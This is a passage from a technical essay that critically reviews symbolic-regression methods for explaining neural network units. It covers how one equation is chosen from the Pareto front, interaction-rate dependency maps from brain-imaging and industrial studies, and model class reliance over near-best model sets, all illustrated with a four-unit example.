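Chen and colleagues measure R² on inputs left out of the fit. The user chooses ρ, which rewards accuracy, and λ, which penalises nodes. R² can't exceed 1, so an exact formula has only a limited advantage. In the example, R² is 0.794 for h1, 0.992 for h1 and h2, and 1 for the exact equation. With the number of units as the complexity, ρ = 1 and λ = 0.01, the scores are 0.794, 0.982 and 0.980, so the equation with h1 and h2, which omits h4, scores highest. With λ = 0.005, the exact equation scores highest.

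Chen and colleagues tried three values of each setting. With 7 and 11 nodes in the two leading equations, six of the nine combinations leave h4 out. They say the rule makes the choice reproducible and non-arbitrary. The choice is reproducible once someone has fixed λ, but whether h4 appears depends entirely on λ. Chu and colleagues rank candidates during their search by R² minus 0.002 per node, which also leaves h4 out, by a margin of 0.00006.

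### Simplicity without noise

AIC, BIC and similar rules were developed for noisy data. They penalize complexity because a long equation can fit noise that doesn't recur in the next sample. Apart from rounding, a network's activations have no such noise. If the researcher allows all of a unit's inputs as predictors and the right operators, some formula matches the unit exactly, even on inputs outside the recorded data. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar point out that any fully connected network with sigmoid activations (smooth S-shaped functions) is technically already a closed-form expression. The most accurate model on the front is therefore the network itself, written as a formula.

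With enough data, the AIC and BIC favor complex models, because almost any real connection would improve the fit enough to be included. Adding a constant to a model improves the AIC if it lowers ln E by more than 2/n, and the BIC if it lowers ln E by more than (ln n)/n, where E is the model's error and n is the number of recorded inputs. With a million inputs, these thresholds correspond to reductions in error of 0.0002% and 0.0014%.

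Description length also favors the exact formula when there is enough data. A neuron with 4,000 incoming weights of 16 bits each has an exact formula of roughly 64,000 bits. If encoding the errors of a short equation takes 5 bits per input, the exact formula gives the smaller total after about 12,800 inputs, and researchers can collect millions from a language model.

The reason to stop earlier is to keep the equation readable, so it would be more honest to set the limit directly, say at five units, and report the remaining error. For a network, that error is a loss of fidelity, meaning that the equation reproduces the network's own values less closely, whether or not those values help the network give correct answers.

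The errors of a short equation are also not random, so a small average error can hide large errors on particular inputs. Suppose h4 is a rare feature that is 10 on one input in a hundred and zero otherwise, which gives it a variance of about 1, as in the example. The equation with h1 and h2 still has an average squared error of about 0.01. But on the inputs where h4 is active, its prediction is off by about 1, as much as if the value of h1 were wrong by a full standard deviation. Someone who cares about rare behaviour should check the errors on those inputs before discarding the longer equation.

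### When overfitting still matters

The argument from exactness fails if there are too few recorded inputs. With only three, an equation that uses h3, h4 and a constant term can almost always match every recorded value of g, because it has three parameters to adjust. Its measured error is then zero, but its average error on new inputs is at least 0.29, the lowest possible with h3 and h4.

In the noisy particle-collision data of Bendavid and colleagues, where each bin gave one row, the number of rows affected which selection rules found the law. PySR's "score" option found it every time, even with just 10 rows, while the "best" option needed at least 30. With 10 and 20 rows, "best" returned an equation with a small extra term, because the overfitted equations had such low errors that the correct equation's error was more than 1.5 times the lowest.

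Missing predictors cause a similar problem, and many other predictors make it worse. If h2 is not in the recordings, its contribution to g looks like noise, and the search may find an unrelated unit that happens to match it. With 200 recorded inputs and 4,095 independent, irrelevant units, the best match typically explains about 7% of the leftover variance by chance. AIC requires a reduction of about 1% and BIC a little under 3%, so both would accept the unit. Their penalties account for the number of constants in an equation but not for the thousands of units the search compared.

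Testing on held-out inputs, which the search never uses, reveals this mistake. The accidental unit lowers the error on the recorded inputs by about 7% and raises it by about the same amount on the held-out ones. With a million recorded inputs, the chance match would explain only about 0.001% of the leftover variance, so recording more inputs largely fixes the problem.

Missing predictors are hard to avoid with learned features. A sparse autoencoder doesn't reproduce a layer's activations perfectly, and the part it misses still affects later layers. So an equation that predicts a later unit from the autoencoder's features generally can't be exact, even though the network has no noise.

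A researcher can easily get held-out inputs by running the network on more text, but they should include different kinds of text. Suppose again that h1 is active on French text and h3 on French accents. If the held-out inputs have the same mixture of text as the original inputs, the error of the equation with h3 and h2 stays at about 0.05. If they also include French without accents and accents in other languages, and the correlation between h1 and h3 drops from 0.98 to 0.5, that error rises to 0.99, while the error of the equation with h1 and h2 stays at 0.01.

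The held-out inputs are no longer a fair test if the researcher also uses them to choose the equation. Chu and colleagues kept a quarter of each data set for a final test and used a separate portion to choose between results. Chen and colleagues had no separate test set. They used cross-validation, which leaves out each fifth of the data in turn, both to tune their settings and to report accuracy, so their figures probably overstate accuracy somewhat, especially on the body-fat data, which has only 252 rows.

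### Measured trade-offs

Chu and colleagues compared their method, LEE, with 19 others on standard collections of problems. This table shows four of the methods. Unlike the "black-box" data sets, the physics problems have known equations. Each entry gives the mean R² on test data and the mean number of nodes after simplification.

| Method | 116 physics equations, no noise | 116 physics equations, noise level 0.1 | 63 black-box data sets |
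| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEE | 0.884 with 9.9 nodes | 0.824 with 10.6 | 0.559 with 9.0 |
| GenSR | 0.987 with 23 | 0.989 with 24 | 0.842 with 35 |
| GP-GOMEA | 0.996 with 35 | 0.996 with 46 | 0.738 with 30 |
| Operon | 0.989 with 70 | 0.985 with 89 | 0.794 with 66 |

On the noise-free physics equations, increasing the size from about 10 nodes to 23 raises R² by 0.10, but a further increase to 35 adds less than 0.01. Operon uses twice as many nodes as GP-GOMEA and is slightly less accurate. With added noise, Operon's equations grow by 19 nodes but are no more accurate on the test data. On the black-box data, the short equations lose much more accuracy. LEE explains 56% of the variance, compared with 84% for GenSR, so a nine-node equation would be a poor summary of many of those data sets.

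Chen and colleagues also tested DeepPySR on physics formulas without noise. For one of them, PySR returned the exact formula with 44 nodes, while DeepPySR returned a close approximation with 37. They attribute this to their selection rule. Because R² is so close to 1, the rule would indeed choose the smaller formula over the exact one under every combination of settings they tried. The node counts call for some caution, because the paper also states a limit of 40 nodes per search, which the 44-node formula exceeds.

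Chen and colleagues report that their rule generally keeps 97–100% of the best performance with 30–50% fewer nodes, but their results for individual data sets vary more. The 34-node formula for body fat has an R² of 0.772, which is 97% of the best result, while the 23-node formula for red wine quality has an R² of 0.363, which is 88% of the best.

In some cases there is no obvious point at which to stop making a formula more complex. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar used PySR to fit formulas to a measured curve that shows how aluminium responds to stretching. R² was 0.73 for a formula with 6 nodes, 0.77 with 10, 0.93 with 15 and 0.97 with 18. A reader could understand the plotted curve at a glance, but the 18-node formula is hard to understand because it has a cosine of an exponential inside another cosine.

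None of these studies fitted equations to the units of a trained network, so we can't tell from them how steep the trade-off is there. A unit that depends mostly on three or four others would have a short, accurate equation, but if a unit adds up thousands of small contributions, an accurate equation might need at least a few hundred terms.

### One equation or the whole front

The case for a single equation is strongest when there is a short law to find, as in the particle-collision data. A physicist who has the law gains little from also having the overfitted versions. A single equation is also easier to test, because it makes one prediction. Finally, a researcher who chooses from the Pareto front after seeing it may pick the equation that suits their theory, and a selection rule fixed in advance prevents this.

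Some programs set the balance between accuracy and simplicity before the user sees any equations. *Data-Efficient Symbolic Regression via Foundation Model Distillation* (Ying, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses a combination of fit and simplicity to guide the search and produces one equation. PySR marks one equation as its selection but also outputs the others (*Features and Options*).

The alternatives matter because the choice is often close. For another quantity in their particle simulations, Bendavid and colleagues list a 3-node equation with a score of 0.359 and a 33-node equation with a score of 0.387. The rule selects the longer equation, but the shorter one is better for a reader who wants the main pattern, which is that the quantity falls in proportion to the particles' combined mass. A 35-node version adds only a small constant to the formula and scores below 0.01.

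Jacobson and colleagues rank their equations but decline to name a best one. Their complexity measure depends on how the network represents an equation, and equations that fit about equally well may imply different mechanisms. For a unit in a network, the front also shows which units matter at each level of detail. In the example, h1 enters first, then h2, then h4, and the front gives the error at each stage. The exact equation alone would give the coefficients but not the error of the shorter versions.

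However, the front doesn't provide much variety. Its members are often extensions of one another, as in the example, and it leaves out near-ties such as h3, which only a rule with some error tolerance would keep. If error is measured on the recorded inputs, the front also includes long, overfitted equations alongside the sound ones.

For trained networks, keeping the whole front seems the better default, as long as the researcher computes it from the error on held-out inputs. Equations that would otherwise make the front by chance then usually drop out, because shorter ones predict new inputs at least as well. However, the whole front can be hard to read because it contains so many equations. Allgaier and colleagues obtained about 20 per brain region, and at that rate a dictionary of 4,096 features would produce about 82,000.

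## Counting which units appear in the equations

The next step reduces each front to a few numbers, most simply by counting how often each unit appears. Allgaier and colleagues did this with brain regions and called the procedure, from the search to the finished map, nonlinear functional mapping.

### From equations to a map

The researcher searches for equations for every variable in turn. Let N(i, j) be the number of equations for target i that contain variable j at least once. The interaction rate of j for i is then

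rate(i, j) = N(i, j) / (N(i, 1) + N(i, 2) + …)

where the sum covers every variable except i itself.

In the four-unit example, the front for g consists of a constant, an equation with h1, one with h1 and h2, and one with h1, h2 and h4. Unit h1 appears in three equations, h2 in two and h4 in one. That makes six appearances, so their rates are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Unit h3 appears in none of the equations, so its rate is zero. Dividing by the number of equations instead would give 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, which add up to more than 1 because some equations contain several units. With the formula above, each target's rates add up to 1.

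The rates for all targets form the dependency map, with one row per target. This is the map for the example if any unit may appear in the equation for any other, all equations are weighted sums, complexity is the number of units, and there is plenty of data:

| Target | g | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| g | – | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |
| h1 | 0.33 | – | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
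| h2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | – | 0 | 0.17 |
| h3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | – | 0 |
| h4 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 | – |

Allgaier and colleagues read a row as one region's relative dependence on each of the others, and a column as a region's influence on the others. "Influence" is a strong word for this, because the column for h1 has the largest total, 2.17, yet part of that total comes from the rows for h2, h3 and h4, which h1 does not affect.

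The map isn't symmetric. Unit h1 has a rate of 1.00 in the row for h3, while h3 has a rate of 0.17 in the row for h1, although their correlation is 0.98. Unit h1 is the only useful predictor of h3. But h1 also has an exact equation in terms of g, h2 and h4, so h3 appears only in the one-unit equation for h1. The asymmetry comes from the number of other good predictors each target has, and it isn't evidence about which unit affects the other.

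A high rate doesn't even require a correlation. Units h1 and h2 vary independently, yet h2 has a rate of 0.33 in the row for h1 because g contains a contribution from h2, and subtracting that contribution improves an estimate of h1 from g. If the researcher allows only units from earlier layers as predictors, just the row for g remains, and these misleading entries disappear.

To find groups, Allgaier and colleagues averaged the rates in the two directions and used the reciprocal of the average as a distance, so two regions with an average rate of 0.2 are at a distance of 5. A standard clustering program then builds a tree by joining the closest pair, then the next closest, and so on. Clustering can reveal which units carry similar information, but the units it joins may not be connected. In the example, it would first join h1 and h3, which have no connection, at a distance of 1.7, and then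 add g and h2 at 2.4.

### The 2015 brain-imaging study

The data came from IMAGEN, a European study of adolescents. Each of 242 participants spent six minutes in a scanner with their eyes open and no task to perform. Functional MRI records changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. Allgaier and colleagues averaged this signal over each of 52 small regions. They chose the regions from networks that earlier research had found to be active together, but the search program had no information about the networks.

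One search per region and person gave about 12,000 fronts, which together contain a quarter of a million equations. Roughly 5,000 of these equations are for region 19, at the back of the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. Region 9, the middle cingulate cortex, appears in 2,990 of them, and the appearances of all regions add up to 22,016. The rate of region 9 for region 19 is 2990/22016, or 0.136, about seven times the rate of about 0.02 that each of the 51 possible predictors would have if all appeared equally often. The rate of region 19 for region 9 is 0.148.

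The highest rates were mostly between regions of the same network. The four regions of the default mode network, for example, form a block on the map. Networks with related functions, such as the three that process vision, form fainter blocks. Since the program had no information about the networks, this is decent evidence that the counts reflect real relationships between the signals. It is not an independent check of causal connections, because the earlier research also identified the networks from regions that were active together.

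To check the map's stability, Allgaier and colleagues repeated the count on 100 random samples of 100 people each. Within most networks, the standard deviation of a rate averaged less than 20% of the rate, though two networks were less stable. Between related networks, it averaged less than 30%. The map of the whole group therefore doesn't depend on a few unusual people.

Allgaier and colleagues also mapped two randomly chosen people individually, and their trees were quite different. Both trees kept parts of the visual cluster together. One kept the default mode network whole, while the other separated one of its four regions from the rest. The group map is an average over people whose own maps may look rather different.

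*Reverse Engineering the Brain with Eureqa*, a similar exploratory study, used only one person per data set and describes its results as preliminary and unvalidated.

### The comparison with correlation

Correlations take far less computation than equations, so the equations are useful only if they provide information that correlations don't. Allgaier and colleagues built a comparable map from correlations by squaring the correlation between each pair of regions, scaling each row to sum to 1, averaging over participants, and clustering the result in the same way.

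The two trees share much of their large-scale structure. One difference is that region 9 is close to its own network and to region 19 in the correlation tree, whereas the equations also connect it with more of the motor system. About 20% of the equations for region 19 contain both region 9 and region 29, which is part of the motor cortex. Allgaier and colleagues attribute the difference to non-linear terms. In many of these equations, regions 9 and 29 appear only in linear terms, but most such equations also have non-linear terms in other regions. The researchers argue that the relationship becomes visible only after accounting for those other terms.

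The comparison can't show this, because it changes two things at once. A correlation measures a linear relationship between two regions, while an equation can be non-linear and can also combine several regions. Combining several regions is enough to produce a difference by itself. Everything in the four-unit example is linear, yet h2 has a rate of 0.33 in the row for h1 even though their correlation is zero. A map made from ordinary regressions with several predictors would have been a better comparison.

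The direct evidence for a non-linear interaction between regions 9 and 29 is weaker. Their product appears in fewer than 2% of the equations (78 equations for region 19, from 21 of the 242 participants). But it always has a positive sign and is sometimes the only term in the equation, so the interaction may well be real in some people.

Allgaier and colleagues also compared the 100 participants who had drunk the most alcohol with the 100 who had drunk the least. The cutoff was low, with two or more lifetime drinks in the first group and one or none in the second. The largest difference was a rate between two regions that was 74% higher among the drinkers, and correlation showed about half of this effect. Another rate was 22% lower among the non-drinkers, and correlation did not show this difference at all. The 22% figure should be treated with caution because random samples of 100 people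 vary by a similar amount, and with 1,326 pairs of regions, a few sizeable differences are likely to occur by chance.

### The test of the non-linear terms

To check whether the non-linear terms apply to other people, Allgaier and colleagues randomly chose 100 participants for training and another 100 for testing. From the training group's equations they collected the simplest non-linear terms, which are reciprocals and the products and quotients of two regions. For each person in the test group they then fitted two stepwise regressions, which select terms one at a time. The first could use only the 51 other regions as linear terms, while the second could also use the non-linear terms from the training group.

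For region 19, the non-linear terms increased the explained variance for every person in the test group, by 12.5% on average and by 42% at most. The average number of terms in the models also grew, from 19 to 46. Adjusted R², which adjusts for extra terms, rose almost as much as the explained variance.

A strength of the test is that the terms came from other people. However, the program selected them and fitted their coefficients on the same scans it used to measure the improvement, and each scan has only 180 rows. If the rows were independent, 27 random terms chosen in advance would explain about 17% of the variance left over by the 19-term model. Adjusted R² corrects for this, but not for the stepwise procedure picking the best terms from a much larger collection. Holding out part of each person's scan would have shown whether the improvement came only from selection and fitting, and so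 would a control with an equally large collection of arbitrary products and quotients.

The elastic net, a second regression method, penalises large coefficients and can keep correlated predictors together. With it, linear models that had 45 terms on average explained about as much variance as the non-linear stepwise models. Non-linear elastic net models did the same with 26 terms, and they scored better on the Akaike information criterion for every person. So the main reason to include the non-linear terms is that they shorten the description, since a linear model with enough terms can be about as accurate. The test examines terms for only one region, so it can't confirm the interaction rates in the other 51 rows.

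Later studies of brain scans give mixed results. Jackson, Hughes and Daley (2018), in *On the Generalizability of Linear and Non-Linear Region of Interest-Based Multivariate Regression*, used the signals of about 50 regions to predict the expected brain response to pictures. They fitted linear and non-linear models to ten people and applied each person's model to the others. The average correlation with the expected response was 0.47 for the linear models and 0.39 for the non-linear ones. On four further people, the linear models averaged 0.53 and the non-linear ones 0.47, which is not a significant difference.

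Hughes and Daley (2019) found that non-linear models predicted new data from the same person better than linear models did, but did worse on other people. The non-linear models also needed fewer regions. In an earlier study, Hughes and Daley reported that non-linear equations explained more of the data from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans, than linear models did. In the 2019 study, they also found that many equations with different operators and regions described the same data acceptably. A count over one equation per target would therefore depend on which of these equations the search happened to return.

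### Variable interaction networks

Researchers in Austria had already built maps from repeated searches on economic and industrial data. In *Macro-Economic Time Series Modeling and Interaction Networks*, Kronberger, Fink and colleagues (2012) used monthly values of 33 economic indicators from the United States, Germany and the euro zone, covering 1980 to 2007. They ran 30 searches for each indicator, with the other 32 as possible predictors, and obtained 990 final equations. They then drew a graph, which they called a variable interaction network, with arrows to each indicator from its three most relevant predictors.

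Their measure of relevance differs from the interaction rate. They didn't limit the count to the final equations, but included every equation in the population at every stage of the search. If a search goes through G generations, the relevance of variable j is

relevance(j) = (1/G) × sum over all generations of (references to j / references to all variables)

and they averaged this over the 30 searches. The 2024 study *Evolving Genetic Programming Tree Models for Predicting the Mechanical Properties* (2024) also counts references from the first generation to the last, in its case to find out what determines the strength of plant fibres.

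A reference is any place in the equation where a variable appears, so the measure depends on how the program writes the formula. Each unit has one reference in h1 (1 + h2), but h1 has two in the equivalent formula h1 + h1 h2. The interaction rate avoids this problem because it only records whether a unit is present.

The economic network has arrows in both directions between many indicators that one would expect to be related, such as German imports and exports. As one would also expect, a chain connects the producer prices of the euro zone, Germany and the United States with American consumer prices.

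An individual equation can omit a variable closely related to the one it predicts. Economists usually link the American help-wanted index, which measures job advertisements in newspapers, to unemployment. The equation that Kronberger and colleagues selected for the index had an R² of 0.82 on later data that the search hadn't used, but it didn't contain the unemployment rate. It used manufacturing payrolls and other signs of economic conditions, along with German wholesale prices. Someone who read only this equation might conclude that unemployment doesn't matter, but in the network, unemployment and the help-wanted index belong to the same large cluster.

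Kommenda, Kronberger and colleagues (2013), in *Data Mining using Unguided Symbolic Regression on a Blast Furnace Dataset*, applied the method to a furnace that produces iron. They had about 5,500 hourly measurements and ran 30 searches for each of 23 targets. In one search they plotted, the amount and oxygen content of the hot air blown into the furnace were the most frequent variables early on, but after 100 generations total humidity had overtaken both. They averaged over the whole search because a count at the end would miss such changes.

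A drawback of averaging is that even a useless variable gets some relevance, because the first generation consists of random equations in which every variable appears about equally often. On the other hand, the average can give relevance to a variable that was nearly as good as the one that eventually replaced it. In the four-unit example, h3 would probably appear in many early equations before h1 replaced it, but its rate on the final front is zero.

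The furnace is a useful example because engineers already know a good deal about it. It melts iron at a rate roughly equal to the total amount of oxygen divided by a number between 220 and 245, depending on how efficiently it runs. One of the equations for the melting rate had an R² of 0.89 and included the amount of hot air, its oxygen content and the cooling losses, all of which are consistent with this relationship. But Kommenda and colleagues say that the equations in general don't match the physical models perfectly.

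### Units that occur in the same term

The interaction rate counts h1 + h2 and h1 × h2 the same way because both equations contain both units, but the effect of h1 depends on the value of h2 only in the product. In the brain study, about 1,000 equations for region 19 contain both region 9 and region 29, but only 78 contain their product.

*GoodRegressor* (Jang, 2025) fits ten equations to different random divisions of the same data. For each combination of variables, it counts the equations with a term containing those variables together and reports the average size of that term's coefficient, after putting all terms on the same scale.

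One data set contains 483 materials that oxygen ions can move through, and the target is the energy an ion needs to move. The average number of oxygen neighbours around each metal ion appears in all ten equations. Of the pairs that include this variable and occur in at least eight equations, its pairing with the ratio of oxygen to metal has the largest coefficients. For a second target, average atomic mass appears often but is not regularly paired with any other variable, and Jang concludes that it acts on its own.

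Sharing a term is weak evidence of an interaction, though. The term h1 (1 + 0.001 h2) contains both units, but h2 hardly changes its value. The terms in Jang's equations are much more complicated, often with one variable nested inside several functions of others. It would be safer to vary the two variables in the equation and check whether the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Jang does plot the predictions for the most important combinations.

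Jang also repeated the whole fit, and the predictions of the old and new combined models had a correlation of 0.98. So the predictions are stable, but the counts might not be. In the four-unit example, two equations with no unit in common, one using h1 and the other h3, also make predictions with a correlation of 0.98.

### Long equations and weak terms

Each equation adds one appearance to the count for every unit it contains, so long equations dominate the map. In the example, the exact equation for g provides three of the six appearances. This is harmless when the long equations are correct, but they are the most likely to contain units that fit the recorded inputs by accident.

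One remedy is to give each equation a total weight of 1 and divide it equally among the units it contains. Unit h1 then receives 1 from the first equation, 1/2 from the second and 1/3 from the third. Another remedy is to remove equations that do badly on held-out inputs before counting. Kommenda and colleagues describe a measure that weights each equation by its accuracy, which avoids having to choose the good equations by hand. Smits, Kordon and colleagues (2006) proposed a similar scheme in *Variable Selection in Industrial Datasets using Pareto Genetic Programming*, scoring variables by the fitness of the equations that contain them. They reported good results on two industrial data sets.

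Variants of the same equation can also distort the count. In PySR's worked example, x0 appears in five of the six equations and x3 in three, so their rates are 0.63 and 0.38. Two of the equations use only x0 and differ by a constant, and the three that use both x0 and x3 differ only in their constants. Counting each set of predictors once gives rates of 0.67 and 0.33. The change is small here, but a search that returns a dozen variants of one long equation could shift the rates a lot.

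A more serious problem is that the count ignores the size of a term, as Allgaier and colleagues acknowledge. If the coefficient of h4 were −0.001 instead of −0.1, its rate would still be 0.17, because the exact equation would still be on the front. The rates on such a front reflect only the order in which units enter, so three units that enter one after another always have rates of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17.

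Weighting each appearance by the size of its coefficient corrects this, provided all units are on the same scale, as in the example. The table compares the methods on the front for g.

| Unit | Plain count | Each equation has a total weight of 1 | Appearances weighted by coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h1 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| h2 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| h4 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The last column is closest to the shares of variance that the units account for (79%, 20% and 0.8%). Weighting each equation by its R² would not have helped much, because even the one-unit equation fits fairly well. The rates would have been 0.48, 0.34 and 0.17.

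Coefficients can mislead too. In 5 h1 − 4 h3, for example, both coefficients are large, but the two units are so similar that their contributions mostly cancel. Coefficients are also hard to compare when a unit appears inside a non-linear function. The alternative is to measure how much the error grows without the unit, which requires going back to the data.

### Near-copies

When two units carry almost the same information, their counts depend on the search. On the exact front for g, the equations use h1 and never h3, although h3 would do nearly as well. With fewer recorded inputs or a less thorough search, some runs would use h3 instead of h1. If this happened in 30% of the runs, the rate of h1 would fall from 0.50 to 0.35, and the rate of h3 would rise from 0 to 0.15.

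With more copies, the most important information in the equation can seem unimportant. If h1 had four near-copies and all five units were used equally often, each would have a rate of 0.10. That is lower than the 0.17 for h4, which accounts for less than 1% of the variance in g. This could easily happen with dictionaries of learned features, since a larger dictionary may split one feature into several similar ones.

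Kommenda and colleagues note that genetic programming tends to keep both of two correlated variables if both are relevant, because it doesn't detect that one is unnecessary. Together, the two variables then appear more often than a single variable would.

Counting by group solves both problems. The researcher puts strongly correlated units into one group and counts an equation once if it contains any member. In the example, the group of h1 and h3 has a rate of 0.50 whichever of them the search selects. The researcher has to decide how strong the correlation must be, and the result no longer distinguishes between members of a group, which is fair when predictions alone can't separate them.

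Correlation between pairs of variables won't reveal every substitute, because a variable may be replaceable only by a combination of others. Kronberger and colleagues point out that if x can be calculated from y and z, the same function can appear in one equation with x and in another with y and z. They find such substitutes using equations the procedure already produces. It models every variable as a target, so the equations for x will show that y and z can replace it. In the example's map, the row for h3 contains only h1, which shows that h1 can replace h3.

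### Equations from the same search

The equations on one front have common ancestors, and the longer ones often extend the shorter ones, so they are not independent evidence. In one participant's search for region 19, all 20 equations contained region 9, possibly because an early equation happened to include it and the others inherited it.

Equations from the same participant are not independent, which makes the rates less precise. Suppose a region appears in every equation for half of the 242 participants and in none for the other half. If all 5,000 equations were independent, the standard error of the 50% share would be 0.7 percentage points. Because only the participants are independent, it is 3.2 points. The subsampling by Allgaier and colleagues handles this correctly because it draws whole participants, with all their equations. The Austrian studies ran 30 separate searches per target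 for a similar reason, and Kronberger and colleagues warn that a variable can be highly relevant in a single search by chance.

A researcher studying one trained network has no group of 242 people to sample, so they would need to both restart the search and draw new inputs, treating each complete search as one observation. Restarting the search on the same recorded inputs shows how much the rates depend on randomness in the search, but measuring how much they depend on the data requires new inputs.

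Running only one search per target would be particularly inadequate for a large dictionary. A front of 20 equations with about four or five units each, like the one for region 19, contains roughly 90 appearances. With 4,095 possible predictors, at least 4,000 would have a rate of exactly zero, and the lowest rate above zero would be about 0.01. Often, a unit would have a rate of zero only because the search never tried it in the right equation.

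### Targets that nothing predicts

Every row of the map adds up to 1, even if the equations for that target fit poorly. Two units can therefore have identical rows even if their predictors explain one almost perfectly and barely explain the other.

In the blast furnace example, the equations for the pressure of the hot air were nearly perfect, while those for the coke reactivity index were inaccurate. The network still has an arrow connecting coke reactivity and the chemical make-up of the furnace's charge, because every target gets three arrows. Kommenda and colleagues advise readers to give little weight to arrows that point to badly predicted targets, and they publish each target's accuracy next to the network.

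Equations can seem to fit a target that has no real connection to the predictors. Jackson and colleagues used a scan of a person at rest to fit models to the response expected from someone looking at pictures. The person had seen no pictures, but the models' outputs still correlated with that response, at 0.35 for the non-linear model and 0.45 for the linear one. A row of interaction rates calculated from such equations would look like any other row.

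The simplest remedy is to print the held-out R² beside each row. Another is to multiply each row by its R², which puts the same information in the map. If the best equation for a target explains 5% of the variance on held-out inputs, the rates in its row will add up to 0.05, and a predictor that accounts for half of the appearances will get 0.025 instead of 0.50.

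## Measuring importance across all near-best models

The Pareto front for g never includes h3, although the equation with h3 and h2 accounts for 96% of the variance. Interaction rates also don't measure how much a unit contributes to an equation. Statisticians have developed methods that avoid both problems by keeping every model whose error is close to the lowest and measuring how much each model relies on each variable.

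### The near-best set

The researcher first chooses a class of models, such as all weighted sums of the recorded units, and a tolerance ε. If E(f) is the error of model f, the near-best set, or Rashomon set, contains every f in the class with

E(f) ≤ E(f*) + ε

where f* is the best model in the class. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, compare models with a reference model chosen in advance, such as a flowchart that a hospital already uses, because the true best model is unknown. Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, use a relative tolerance and accept models with E(f) ≤ (1 + ε) E(f*). For a unit with an exact equation, this has the same drawback as PySR's "best" option, because only exact equations qualify.

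For the four-unit example, let the class be all least-squares fits to g, made with plenty of data, that use some subset of h1 to h4. Six of the 16 subsets give a fit with an error of at most 0.05.

| Units available to the fit | Mean squared error | On the Pareto front? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h1, h2, h4 | 0 | yes |
| h1, h2, h3, h4 | 0 | no |
| h1, h2 | 0.01 | yes |
| h1, h2, h3 | 0.01 | no |
| h2, h3, h4 | 0.0396 | no |
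| h2, h3 | 0.0496 | no |

The front also contains the constant and h1 alone, but their errors are far above the limit. The front shows how the error falls as equations get longer, while the near-best set shows how much accurate equations can differ from one another.

In this set, h2 appears 6 times, h1 and h3 appear 4 times each, and h4 appears 3 times. Unit h3 appears as often as h1 even though h3 has no weight into g. In two of h3's four appearances, its coefficient is zero because h1 already supplies everything h3 could.

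### The lowest and highest reliance

Fisher and colleagues measure how much a single model relies on a variable by making that variable uninformative. They give each input the variable's value from another, randomly chosen input, leave everything else unchanged, and compute the error again. Model reliance is the ratio of the new error to the old one, so 1 means no reliance. It can also be defined as the difference between the two errors. For a weighted sum with coefficients b and squared error, the difference for variable j is

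rise(j) = 2 b(j) × [Cov(y, x(j)) − sum over the other variables k of b(k) Cov(x(k), x(j))]

where y is the target and Cov is the covariance. In the equation h1 + 0.5 h2, shuffling h1 raises the error by 2. The equation loses the correct contribution of h1, which has variance 1, and gains an unrelated one that also has variance 1.

For units in a network, the difference is a better measure than the ratio. Fisher and colleagues have to assume that no model in the class has zero error, because zero error would make the ratio infinite. The ratio can be misleading even when no equation is exact. Shuffling h2 raises the error by 0.5 in all six models, but the ratio is 51 for the fit with h1 and h2 and 11 for the fit with h3 and h2, only because the second fit started with a larger error.

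Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the near-best set:

lowest = min of rise(j) over all f in the set

highest = max of rise(j) over all f in the set

| Unit | Appearances in the six models | Lowest rise in error | Highest rise in error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| h2 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| h3 | 4 | 0 | 1.92 |
| h4 | 3 | 0 | 0.02 |

A researcher can drop a variable with little loss in performance if its highest value is low, as for h4. If the lowest value is high, as for h2, every good model depends on the variable. Units h1 and h4 have similar counts, but their highest values differ by a factor of 100. The wide ranges for h1 and h3 show that some good models rely on them heavily and others perform well without them. The ranges don't show which of the two is connected to g.

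A simple way to check whether a variable is replaceable is to remove it and fit again. The lowest possible error is 0.0396 without h1, which is within the tolerance, and 0.25 without h2. Fisher and colleagues point out that this compares two models and so doesn't measure how much either relies on the variable. The fit with h1 and h2 relies heavily on h1, even though another fit is within the tolerance without it.

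They also describe a conditional version of reliance, which measures only the information in a variable that the other variables don't contain. In the example, this means replacing h1 with a random value that is plausible given h3. The error then rises by 0.08 instead of 2, because h3 already determines most of h1.

Fisher and colleagues applied model class reliance to COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They couldn't inspect the program, so they studied a class of flexible models that predict its scores. They concluded that race, sex and variables that stand in for them were probably not the dominant factors in those scores. This conclusion assumes that the class contains at least one accurate model that relies on these variables as much as COMPAS does. A researcher who describes a network with short equations makes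 a similar assumption.

Fisher and colleagues also prove limits on how far the range estimated from a sample can be from the true range. The proofs require independent observations and bounded losses, and some also limit how flexible the model class can be. The resulting intervals are too wide to be practical, so in their applications Fisher and colleagues use resampling to estimate uncertainty.

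### The tolerance and the model class

The range depends on the tolerance, which the researcher has to choose. These are the ranges for the example at four tolerances:

| Tolerance | Models in the set | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 0 to 2 | 0.5 | 0 to 1.92 | 0 to 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 12 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.92 | 0 to 0.02 |

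At a tolerance of 0.02, h1 is essential and h3 is useless. At 0.05, either can replace the other. Someone could therefore support either conclusion by choosing which row to report. Reporting the tolerance at which each unit becomes replaceable is more informative. This is 0.0396 for h1, 0.25 for h2, zero for h3 and 0.01 for h4. Fisher and colleagues' procedure for calculating the range gives bounds for every tolerance at once, so reporting several takes little extra work.

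The choice of model class matters just as much. The six models above are least-squares fits, so each uses the best coefficients for its units. Suppose we keep the tolerance at 0.05 but let the class include weighted sums with any coefficients.

| Unit | Least-squares fits only | Any coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h1 | 0 to 2 | −0.01 to 8.88 |
| h2 | 0.5 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| h3 | 0 to 1.92 | −0.02 to 2.45 |
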